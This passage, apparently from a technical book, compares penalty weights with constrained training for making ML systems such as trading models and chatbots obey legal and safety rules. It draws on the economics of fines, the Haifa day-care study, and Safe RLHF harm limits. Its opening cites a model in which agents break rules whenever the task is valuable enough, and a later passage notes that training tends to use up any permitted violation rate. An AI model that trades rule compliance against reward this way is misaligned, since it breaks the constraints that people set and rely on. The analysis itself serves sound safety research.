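Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that choose between completing a task and observing a rule. In their model, copies of an agent multiply or die out depending on whether they took the action that the environment rewarded. One kind of agent scores both actions with fixed weights and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the difference in scores into a probability of breaking the rule. If the rule is worth 4 points and the task is worth 1, the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time. It does so half the time when the task is worth 4 points, and 98% of the time when the task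 is worth 8. Brennan and colleagues show that a valuable enough task makes the agent almost certain to break the rule, even where people never reward doing so. They also show that the best fixed weights fall short when some situations involve absolute rules and others involve real trade-offs, because the same weights have to serve both.

Setting λ extremely high does no harm in the example with one security, because every weight above the highest possible return gives the same holding of zero. It can cause problems in a neural network, where the same parameters determine every holding. The slopes of the penalty become much larger than those of the task, so training can become unstable or focus on removing trivial violations. A huge weight also magnifies mistakes in the measure, so if a recogniser wrongly gives a clean company a small score, a large enough λ bars that company too.

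### Trial and error, and estimates of harm

Most simply, a designer can train the model at several weights and compare the results. A short argument shows why this search is orderly. Let a low weight λ₁ produce a portfolio with task loss T₁ and violation V₁, and let a higher weight λ₂ produce T₂ and V₂. Each portfolio is the best one at its own weight, so

T₁ + λ₁V₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁V₂

T₂ + λ₂V₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂V₁

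Adding the two lines and cancelling the task losses leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(V₂ − V₁) ≤ 0, so V₂ cannot exceed V₁. The first line then implies that T₂ is at least as large as T₁. Raising the weight therefore never increases the measured violation or improves task performance. This result assumes that training finds the true minimum, which is not guaranteed for a deep network, and it covers only the violation measured on the training data.

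The designer can therefore start low and raise λ until the violation is acceptable. SearchFair does a faster version of this search by repeated halving, with a target gap of zero. Without a target, the designer has results for a range of weights but no reason to choose one weight over another. After the risk charge, the barred security is worth $96,000 to the fund. At λ = 0.03 the fund keeps $82,500 of that, and at λ = 0.08 it keeps nothing. A team comparing these figures will be tempted to choose the weight by how much profit it leaves.

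Expert judgment of harm gives a reason for choosing a particular λ. If a panel estimates that each dollar invested in the security does three cents of damage to people outside the fund, then λ should be 0.03. The fund will then hold 12.5%, which economists would call the right amount, since any further dollar would do more harm than good. The estimate has to be fairly precise, because estimates of one cent and eight cents would lead to holdings of 17.5% and zero. For a sanctioned security the estimate is irrelevant, because the law forbids the purchase however much or little harm a panel thinks it does.

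### Expected fines

A designer can instead take the weight from the law's penalties, by multiplying the fine by the chance of detection. Suppose a breach would earn a company $5 million, the fine is $20 million and regulators detect one breach in five. The expected fine is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, so the company gains $1 million on average from the breach. A system trained to maximise average profit with this penalty will break the law whenever it can. With the other figures unchanged, the breach becomes unprofitable only if the chance of detection rises above 25% or the fine rises above $25 million.

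The designer divides the expected fine by the size of the breach to get the weight, λ. If the $5 million came from a $50 million position, λ would be 8 cents per dollar, compared with a return of 10 cents.

The reasoning behind adding a penalty to a single machine's loss goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the chance of conviction and the size and form of the punishment as quantities for the state to choose. Both crime and efforts to fight it impose losses on society. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics explains that there is therefore an optimal amount of crime, which minimises society's total loss, and that the purpose of criminal law becomes assessing harm and enforcing the right compensation.

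A 20% chance of a $20 million fine, a 2% chance of a $200 million fine and an 80% chance of a $5 million fine all cost $4 million on average, so they are the same to somebody who cares only about averages. A state can therefore save money on police by raising fines. Becker added that people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. A trading network's response depends on its loss. Training on average profit counts the three fines equally. Training on the Sharpe ratio would count the $200 million fine as by far the worst, because its standard deviation is $28 million, compared with $8 million for the $20 million fine and $2 million for the $5 million fine.

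A weight set to the expected fine depends on enforcement as well as the law. If budget cuts reduce detection from 20% to 10%, λ halves, even though the law hasn't changed. The designer's system then obeys the law only as far as the regulator can enforce it. She could instead leave out the chance of detection and use the full $20 million fine as the weight, which would outweigh a gain of $5 million but not one of $25 million.

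### Prices and sanctions

Becker's approach treats a fine as one more cost of doing business, which the legal scholar Robert Cooter thought incomplete. His 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions* defines a price as a cost for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden. A parking ticket and a fine for drunk driving both take money from a driver. But courts seldom raise the fine for a second parking offence, so in practice it is the price of a convenience, whereas they readily raise it for a second conviction for drunk driving, which is forbidden even to drivers willing to pay.

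*The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), the journal *Regulation*'s summary of the article, explains how prices and sanctions affect behaviour. Under a price, doing a little more of the activity costs a little more money, so people adjust how much they do whenever the price changes. Under a sanction, punishment starts abruptly at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, and it is usually more than enough to deter. Few people are therefore close to undecided about crossing the line, so moderate changes in the punishment have little effect, but moving the line has a large effect.

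The same pattern holds for the barred security. Now a single fine for holding any amount replaces the tax on each dollar, and the chance of detection stays at 20%. The security is worth $96,000 to the fund, so the fine deters if it exceeds $96,000 / 0.2 = $480,000. With a $500,000 fine, the fund holds none of the security, and raising the fine to $5 million has no further effect. The fund returns to its full 20% holding if the fine is $400,000, because the fine is the same however much it holds.

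Gradient descent cannot work with a yes-or-no penalty, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Designers usually replace it with a penalty that grows with each dollar of violation. In Cooter's terms, this turns a sanction into a price, regardless of the law's purpose.

The summary in *Regulation* also gives a test for laws that are hard to classify. A price usually varies with the harm and ignores the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually varies with the state of mind and need not vary with the harm. By that test λ × violation is a price, because it charges the same for a deliberate purchase as for an accidental one. Cooter advises officials to set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and a sanction if they know the right level but can't measure the harm. High turnover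 in a portfolio therefore suits a price, since every trade has a measurable cost and the best amount of trading is unknown. Forced labour suits a sanction, since the right amount is zero and hardly anyone could say how many cents of harm a dollar of investment does.

### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported that fining parents for collecting their children late from day care led to more late arrivals, although economists had generally assumed that even a small fine would discourage the behaviour it penalised. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10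 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. In the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

Averaged over the centres in each group, the number of late arrivals per centre per week was:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
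| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they cannot decide between them from their data. The first is that parents might have feared something drastic, such as losing the place, because the contract had said nothing about lateness, and then inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The second is that parents had felt bound by a social norm not to exploit a teacher's kindness, but once waiting had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. The fine was also low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

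The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment could have run as described. A 2005 Econlib post quotes him complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, the researcher Nick Brown adds that the number of children in each centre never seems to change, and that the experimenters told Rubinstein they had lost the list of staff names. The missing checks are a more serious problem than the unchanging number of children, which is weak evidence because the paper gives one total per centre that could simply be enrolment.

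*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes an eighteen-week repeat in ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further when it ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before the fine. The only report of the repeat is a short draft by the same two researchers. Commenters on Gelman's blog also discuss an online survey in which people said a fine would make them more punctual, but people's predictions about themselves are poor evidence against a field experiment.

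A laboratory experiment in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) helps explain the mixed results. Participants received payment in advance for a tedious task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants owed the partner nothing for failing, some owed a small fine, and others owed a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the fines made people who cared about others less reliable and selfish people more reliable. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it no longer looked like payment for the extra work, people who cared about others became more reliable.

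### A machine without guilt

The increase in Haifa has no counterpart in a model that fully minimises its loss because, by the two inequalities, a higher weight cannot increase the measured violation. A penalty cannot displace the model's guilt or dispel its fear of some unstated consequence, since it has neither. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which people could take money. A fee paid beforehand reduced the amount they took, but a fine of equal value paid afterwards had no significant overall effect. The fee and the fine would be the same term in a loss, so the distinction would make no difference to the model.

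A penalty term acts as a price just as a fine does, but a model has no conscience to supplement it. Cooter (1998), in *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, recalls the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's advice to look at law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about material consequences. Cooter objects that legal systems work best when most people obey without coercion because they have internalised some morality. Before the fine, the parents in Haifa were on time for about 95% of collections, though there was no charge for lateness. At λ = 0, the fund takes its full 20% of the barred security. A legislator can set a modest fine and rely on conscience for the rest, but a designer has to choose a weight large enough to offset the entire gain from breaking the clause.

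Removing the penalty also has a different effect from removing the fine. Parents kept arriving late after the fine ended, but if the fund deletes the penalty and retrains, the holding returns to its level before the penalty was added.

The people who work with the machine do feel guilt. Analysts who would once have refused to buy a sanctioned share may feel less guilty when a system puts 12.5% of the portfolio in one because somebody set λ to 0.03. No experiment described here tests this, but it is the most likely way for the effect seen in Haifa to occur at a trading firm.

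### Varying the weight in a simulated options market

Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, tested how raising the penalty weight affects trading agents. (This is a different Zhang from the one who worked on the Sharpe-ratio network.) The "laws" in the title are relations between option prices that must hold if nobody can make money without risk, not statutes.

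One such relation concerns call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. For three calls on the same share with strikes of $90, $100 and $110, twice the price of the middle one may not exceed the combined price of the other two. If they cost $12, $8 and $3, a trader can buy the outer two for $15 and sell two of the middle one for $16. She keeps the $1 difference, and the combination can never cost her anything later. Another relation requires a call that lasts longer to cost at least as much as a shorter one with the same strike.

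Zhang built an artificial market that always obeys these relations and trained a neural network to imitate it. The network made small errors, so its simulated prices sometimes broke the relations and allowed profits that were impossible in the artificial market. Zhang then trained agents to trade in the network's simulation, some on profit alone and others with a penalty as well. The penalty was half the squared distance between the simulated prices, expressed as volatilities, and the nearest set that obeys the relations, multiplied by a weight that Zhang varied across training runs.

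Every agent that used the penalty, whatever its weight, earned an average profit of zero or less per step. A strategy that never traded earned about 0.0191 and held up far better when Zhang added market shocks. Zhang concludes that penalties that a program can check exactly are not enough to align an agent with a set of laws, and recommends building the laws into the system's structure.

The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. Agents that can't beat doing nothing may have learned badly, in which case the result is little evidence about the effect of penalties. A strategy with no positions also makes a profit, which is odd, and Zhang's explanation, that the underlying market obeys the laws and the shocks are symmetric, doesn't obviously account for it. The agents learned by reinforcement in a synthetic market, so the numbers don't apply to a supervised model of real shares. Zhang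 also states a theorem that beyond some threshold a heavier penalty must reduce profit. For an exact minimiser, most of the theorem follows from the two inequalities above.

The shape of the penalty affects whether a finite weight can remove the incentive to depart from lawful prices. Zhang proves that the profit available from the network's errors grows at most in proportion to the distance d from those prices. Suppose the profit reaches that maximum, k × d, and an agent can choose d. Subtracting a penalty of (λ/2)d² makes d = k/λ the most profitable distance, which shrinks as the weight λ rises but never reaches zero. The barred security behaved the same way under a quadratic penalty. A penalty proportional to the distance, λd, would remove the incentive once λ reached k.

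### Where penalties do well

Penalties are popular largely because a designer can add one term to the loss without changing the network or the training procedure. The term also gives training a direction from any starting point, so a model that initially puts half the money in forbidden shares improves step by step.

Penalties can also handle requirements that conflict. Suppose a client wants at least 30% of the fund in mining, the fund's own policy allows at most 20% in companies with open labour complaints, and every available mining company has one. No portfolio satisfies both requirements, so a procedure that treats them as strict limits cannot return one. Two quadratic penalties of equal weight give 25% in mining, or 27.5% if the client's requirement has three times the weight. Linear penalties would fully satisfy whichever requirement had the larger weight. Using penalties at least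 gives the designer a portfolio to examine, though whether a compromise is acceptable depends on the requirements.

A graded penalty also does less harm when the clause is mistaken. Brennan and colleagues point out that a hard prohibition can prevent a single disastrous violation, but is harmful if the prohibition is wrong. If a recogniser wrongly flags a good company, a moderate penalty reduces the holding, and strong enough evidence of a high return can still bring the company back in. For a sanctioned company this flexibility is a fault, and it let C back into the portfolio at a return of 12%.

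Penalties work best when the law or the client permits an activity as long as its cost is counted. Khubiyev and colleagues' penalty for trading too much or too little is a good example, since a turnover of 1.1 instead of 1.0 does no serious harm, and on some days the extra trades are worth their cost. A fund could treat the carbon emissions of its holdings the same way, by charging a set number of dollars per tonne. If the portfolio then holds more of an asset because its return has risen, the price is working as intended. If the fund knows what level of emissions it will accept but not what price to set, it can let the training procedure adjust the weight until the portfolio meets that level.

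## Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who knows what level of violation is acceptable can write that level into the problem and ask for the best model that stays within it:

minimise task loss, subject to violation ≤ ε

Here ε is the limit, in the same units as the violation measure. For the barred security, ε = 0 is a ban, and ε = 0.05 lets the fund keep up to 5% of its money there. A model that exceeds the limit does not count as a solution, however high its returns. Researchers call this constrained learning.

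### How the Lagrangian method finds a weight

With large networks, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which resembles a penalty with an adjustable weight. It adds λ × (violation − ε) to the task loss and calls λ a Lagrange multiplier. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and move the model's parameters downhill on the total loss.
2. Change λ to λ + η × (violation − ε), or to zero if the result is negative.

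The number η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ rises while the violation is above the limit, which gives the violation more weight relative to the task, and falls while the violation is below the limit. A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

Suppose the fund allows no holding of the barred security (ε = 0) and sets η to 0.2. To simplify the arithmetic, assume step 1 goes straight to the best holding for the current λ. That holding is (r − λ)/0.4, where r is the expected return.

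| Stage | Expected return | λ | Holding (w) | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 0 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| One update later | 8% | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Two updates later | 8% | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| Settled | 8% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| The return rises | 12% | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| One update later | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| Settled again | 12% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed weight of 0.08, the model put $1.2 million back into the security when the return rose. With a limit, the multiplier λ rises from 0.08 to 0.12 without anyone choosing the new number. This happens only if the fund retrains the model on the new returns, and the fund shouldn't trade on the portfolios the model produces while λ is still rising.

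If the limit is 5% and the return is 8%, the multiplier settles at 0.06. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) explains that a multiplier measures how sensitive performance is to the limit. Raising this limit by one percentage point would let the fund invest another $120,000 and gain about 0.06 × $120,000, or $7,200. A multiplier of zero means the limit costs the fund nothing, because the fund would have stayed within it anyway.

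### A strategy that no weight selects

In that example, the limit is only a convenient way of finding the right weight. Other problems have no right weight. Suppose a fund must choose one of three strategies, and it scores each one as return − λ × harm:

| Strategy | Return | Harm | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
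| Moderate | 5 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under a harm limit of 4, Moderate is the best choice, since Aggressive breaks the limit and Clean earns less. With a penalty weight λ instead of a limit, Moderate never scores highest, because it beats Aggressive only when λ is above 0.83 and beats Clean only when λ is below 0.75. As λ rises, the highest-scoring option changes from Aggressive to Clean at 0.8.

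A graph with harm on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis shows why. For any given λ, points with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope λ, and the highest-scoring strategy is the last one the line touches as it slides upward. Moderate, with a harm of 4 and a return of 5, lies just below the line from Clean to Aggressive, which has a return of 5.2 at that harm. A line sliding upward therefore always passes Moderate before it has passed both of the others. If Moderate returned 5.3, it would score highest at a weight of 0.8.

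The same thing happens with any number of options. The ones worth considering are those that no other option beats on both counts, and they form a trade-off curve called the Pareto front. A weighted sum can reach only the outer, convex part of the curve, where a straight line can touch it from outside, so it misses every option in a dent. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the theorem that if the problem is convex, every point on the front can be reached with some set of weights, but otherwise parts of the front may be out of reach whatever the weights. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the whole curve bends inward, a weighted sum can reach only its two ends. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that a neural network with only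 two layers, both linear, is enough to put some trade-offs out of reach.

It is less clear how much these dents matter in practice. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) raised the possibility that the curve between fairness and accuracy might have them, and proposed another way of combining the two measures that can find the points inside them. But when *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method of that kind on the Adult census data, the two curves looked similar, although the weighted sum needed more trials to cover its curve.

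Dents also disappear if the fund can divide its money. Putting 40% in Aggressive and 60% in Clean gives a harm of 4 and a return of 5.2, which is better than Moderate. Even then, the limit identifies the right split but the weight doesn't, because at λ = 0.8 every split between the two has the same score. And we can't expect a model made from 40% of one neural network's parameters and 60% of another's to behave like the average of the two.

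### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) combine these points in *Position* to argue against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. To prove that a weight can fail, they use a model with one parameter, x, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. As x increases, the task loss, cos x, falls from 1 to 0, while the violation, sin x, rises from 0 to 1. If the violation is limited to 0.5, the best permitted x is 30 degrees, where the loss is about 0.87.

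A designer who uses a penalty minimises cos x + λ sin x instead. This total is 1 at 0 degrees and λ at 90 degrees, and it bulges upward in between, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. If λ is below 1, training goes to 90 degrees, where the violation is twice the limit, and if λ is above 1, it goes to 0 degrees, where there is no violation but the loss is at its highest. The correct Lagrange multiplier for this limit is about 0.58, but when it is used as a fixed weight, 30 degrees is the highest point on the curve and training still goes to 90 degrees.

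Ramirez and colleagues report that the basic Lagrangian method also fails here, either oscillating around the answer or getting stuck at one end. It would fail similarly on the three strategies above. λ would rise while the fund used Aggressive and fall while it used Clean, so the fund would switch between them without ever trying Moderate. A limit defines the right answer, but the simplest training method may not find it. Ramirez and colleagues solved the cosine problem with a damped update, which responds to changes in the violation as well as its size. With damping, training reached the correct x at every limit they tested.

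They also show how much work the search for a weight can take. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with the requirement that it use at most 50% of its connections, and looked for a suitable weight by repeatedly halving the search range:

| Training run | Weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
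| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues accepted the seventh result because it was within one percentage point of the target. They say a constrained method can reach the target in a single run, which in their timings took only 1.6% longer than a run with a penalty. They also say that overshooting the target hurts performance, but their figures barely support this, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one that kept only a quarter of the connections.

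Overshooting the target hurt performance far more in their classification task. The data were 400 points, half of them in class 0, and the model had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried twenty weights between 0 and 100. The fourteen lowest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six highest raised it to about 75% or more, so none met the target closely. They then used the same twenty numbers as values of η in the Lagrangian method. Fifteen brought the average to 70%, and the other five missed it because they changed the multiplier too slowly. The model that met the target classified 84% of the points correctly, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it.

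Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, which seems likely because the multiplier settled at 1.83. The experiment is good evidence that η is easier to guess than λ. A badly chosen λ changes the problem being solved, while a badly chosen η only makes training slow or unstable.

For legal and moral clauses, their argument about accountability matters more than the time saved. Suppose the expected return on the barred security is 8% and someone at the fund lowers λ from 0.08 to 0.06. The holding rises from zero to 5% of the fund, or $600,000. Raising the limit from 0 to 5% would have the same effect. A colleague who notices the new weight will probably take it for routine tuning, but a compliance officer who sees the new limit will know what it permits. Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated level is a claim about the model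 that other people can check and dispute.

This advantage depends on the violation measure staying the same. The fund could keep its limit at zero but quietly remove a subsidiary from the list of barred companies, or raise the score at which its recogniser classifies a firm as using forced labour. A team that trains with fixed weights can also publish a target and reject any model that misses it, but it has then adopted a limit and is meeting it by trial and error.

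In response to objections, Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference, or a quantity with no clear threshold, because a limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. They also agree that penalties are simple and often work well enough, but reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as compliance. Their answer to the objection that constrained training is hard is less convincing. They admit that it can oscillate or diverge, and that damping adds settings to tune, but say that a penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. That is true, but training with a fixed weight usually converges, and a designer can at least examine the result. They also concede that a model may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, though the same is true of a model trained with a penalty.

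### Limits on unfairness

Training under a limit on the gap in approval rates also needs a surrogate. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) points out that a model trained this way will meet the limit on the surrogate, which may not be the intended limit. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, the model would have met the surrogate limit despite a true gap of 20 points.

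That paper and *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) avoid the problem by using both measures. They update the parameters with the surrogate, because that step requires a slope, but they can update the multiplier with the true gap, because that step requires only a number. The multiplier then keeps rising until the actual approval rates meet the limit. The surrogate's slope still has to point in roughly the right direction, since increasing the weight on a misleading slope will not close the gap.

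Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, tested limits on American census data. They trained a model to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, with a limit on the difference between its average loss for white and non-white people. The table gives results for people the model had not seen. The gap index is the average distance between each group's rate of positive predictions and the mean of the two rates.

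| Training method | Gap index | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.098 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 0.091 | 21.1% |
| Limit (a smoothed Lagrangian method) | 0.083 | 22.3% |

The limit reduced the gap more than the penalty did but also lowered accuracy more, and neither removed much of the gap. In a second test, on five groups defined by marital status in Virginia, a well-tuned penalty did about as well as the limits. But Kliachkin and colleagues needed preliminary runs to find the penalty's weight, and the results were sensitive to that choice. As in the handwriting experiment, the main benefit of the limit was a shorter search for a good setting.

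### Limits on harmful answers

A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless, so developers of language models have to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Many of them use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. It then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm, using a multiplier to set the balance between the two.

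Judging helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Human labellers judged 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts harmful, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training. People also rated the answers as more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used fresh labels, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, which is a better test of its effect. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and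 2 still gave worse results than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tried no weight between 2 and 5.

They wanted to limit the harm score of every answer, but they could not easily guarantee this with reinforcement learning. They limited the average score instead, which allows some harmful answers if the rest are safe enough.

Some later systems state the limit as a rate, which is easier to understand than an average score. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) counts each attempt as a violation or not, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in 1% of attempts. In one test, an agent had to cross a simulated grid without stepping on lava or running its battery low, with a 1% limit on each.

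Girgis and colleagues also found that multipliers can interfere with one another. They used GRPO, a popular method that compares several attempts at the same task and divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If a designer adds up the reward and the penalties before dividing, changing one multiplier changes the spread, which alters the influence of the reward and every other clause. Strengthening the rule about lava could therefore weaken the rule about the battery. Girgis and colleagues solved this by dividing the reward and each penalty by its own spread before adding them up. Their method kept closer to its limits on the grid, in a driving benchmark and in a mathematics task, without losing performance.

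*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains language-model agents to work within budgets but allows them to overspend at a stated rate. Each budget has a multiplier that rises when agents overspend more often than this rate and falls when they overspend less often. The paper shows that if a multiplier settles strictly between zero and its cap, the agents overspend at exactly the permitted rate. The limit in effect becomes a target, so if breaking a rule increases the reward and the designer allows violations 1% of the time, training will tend to produce violations 1% of the time. LaCroix and Bengio made the same point about companies that operate at the edge of what regulations allow.

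Designers can also apply a multiplier without retraining the language model. In one version of the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the model writes several answers. A program adjusts λ so that expected harm meets the limit, then picks the answer with the best combination of helpfulness and harm. Adjusting λ is much easier than retraining the model because λ is a single number. This version did best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, and came close to methods that retrain it.

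### Multipliers that never settle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, describe the usual alternating updates as computationally demanding and often unstable. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) also says that these updates are popular but often fail. The trouble arises because the multiplier responds late. A high violation pushes the multiplier up, which then pushes the violation too low, and by the time the multiplier has come down, the violation is rising again.

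*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a simple problem in which these swings grow. In its simplest case, with a step size of α, each round of updates multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per round and doubles in about 140 rounds. The average over all rounds can still be correct, but developers release the last model. The barred security avoided this problem because its risk charge curves the loss, which damps the swings.

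Li and colleagues' remedy is to update the multiplier using twice the current excess minus the previous one. If the excess over the limit has fallen from 5 to 3, the ordinary update raises the multiplier in proportion to 3, while theirs raises it in proportion to 1, so the multiplier slows down before it overshoots. In a test on the reproduced Alpaca-7B, their version met the safety limit and the ordinary version ended up less safe. They chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable, so the test shows that the remedy works but not how often developers need it.

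*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) responds to the same instability by going back to a fixed weight, which it applies only to average harm above the limit. This is the hinge penalty again, which can select options in a dent. For the three strategies, a penalty of λ × max(0, harm − 4) gives scores of 10 − 6λ for Aggressive, 5 for Moderate and 2 for Clean, so Moderate wins whenever λ is above 0.83. No weight could select Moderate when the penalty was proportional to total harm. But a fixed weight still fails if the return from exceeding the limit grows large enough. If Aggressive returned 20 instead of 10, the fund would need a λ above 2.5 to select Moderate.

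### Choosing levels and resolving conflicts

Sanctions law sets the limit at zero, but many clauses leave the level open. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the harmfulness of a language model's answers, describes the threshold as "user-specified". Dai and colleagues call their level a hyperparameter, the usual word for a setting that engineers tune. Engineers who treat a limit this way can relax it almost as quietly as they can lower a weight. Legislation may not help them choose a level. Kliachkin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and other laws require developers to remove bias, although nobody has agreed on what bias is. The fund can see from the multiplier that a looser limit would earn about $7,000 per percentage point, but the multiplier doesn't measure the harm.

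Limits can also contradict each other, as the mining client's minimum of 30% and the fund's own cap of 20% do. At 25%, the portfolio breaks each limit by five percentage points, so both multipliers rise by the same amount at every update. Their effects cancel out, and the portfolio stays at 25% while the multipliers grow forever. Ramirez and colleagues point out that endless growth often means a limit is impossible to meet. This is a useful warning that quadratic penalties don't provide, but someone still has to decide which requirement to relax.

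Some conflicts are mathematical. Kliachkin and colleagues explain that most measures of group fairness combine three basic criteria, which a model cannot minimise simultaneously. If a regulator set strict limits on all three, perhaps no model could comply.

The guarantees for constrained training generally assume there is no such conflict. Li and colleagues' proof applies only if some model meets every limit with room to spare. An absolute ban leaves no room, because a violation rate cannot be lower than zero. A language model with a softmax output, like the portfolio network, cannot even reach zero. To rule out an answer completely, a designer has to block it when the system chooses its output.

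## Applying the clause in training or at the point of decision

The fund can enforce its clauses during training, by adding a penalty that makes barred companies look unattractive in the forecasts. Or it can train the forecaster on returns alone and have the decision rule block the purchase of barred companies' shares.

### What a penalty does to a forecast

In the small model from the start, the forecast was φ times a price signal, and training on squared error alone settled at φ = 2.21. Suppose the fund adds a penalty of 2 × the forecast for C to that loss. The best φ falls to 1.57:

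| Company | Forecast without the penalty | Forecast with the penalty | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4% | 3.1% | 5% |
| B | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| C | 6.6% | 4.7% | 7% |

The penalty has made the forecast for A much worse, though no clause concerns A. It also hasn't kept the fund out of C. All three forecasts shrank by the same factor, so the decision rule still puts $6 million there.

A larger network with sanctions status among its inputs could lower the forecast for C alone. The fund would then avoid C, but only because the forecast was wrong. An analyst who used the same model to value a client's existing C shares would undervalue them. If the government lifted the sanctions, the fund would have to retrain the model.

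If the decision rule enforces the clauses instead, the forecasts don't change. The rule excludes B and C and puts the whole $12 million in A, for a profit of $600,000, which is $20,000 less than the fund made when it ignored both clauses. When the sanctions end, the restriction can be lifted by deleting a line from a list.

### Missed pneumonia

Medical diagnosis raises the same choice. A doctor may think missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build this judgment into training by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. They could also train the model without this weighting and apply the doctor's judgment to its output.

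Applying it afterwards takes one line of algebra. Let q be the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and let a false alarm cost 1. Staying silent has an expected cost of 99q, and flagging the image has an expected cost of 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when

99q > 1 − q, which means q > 1%

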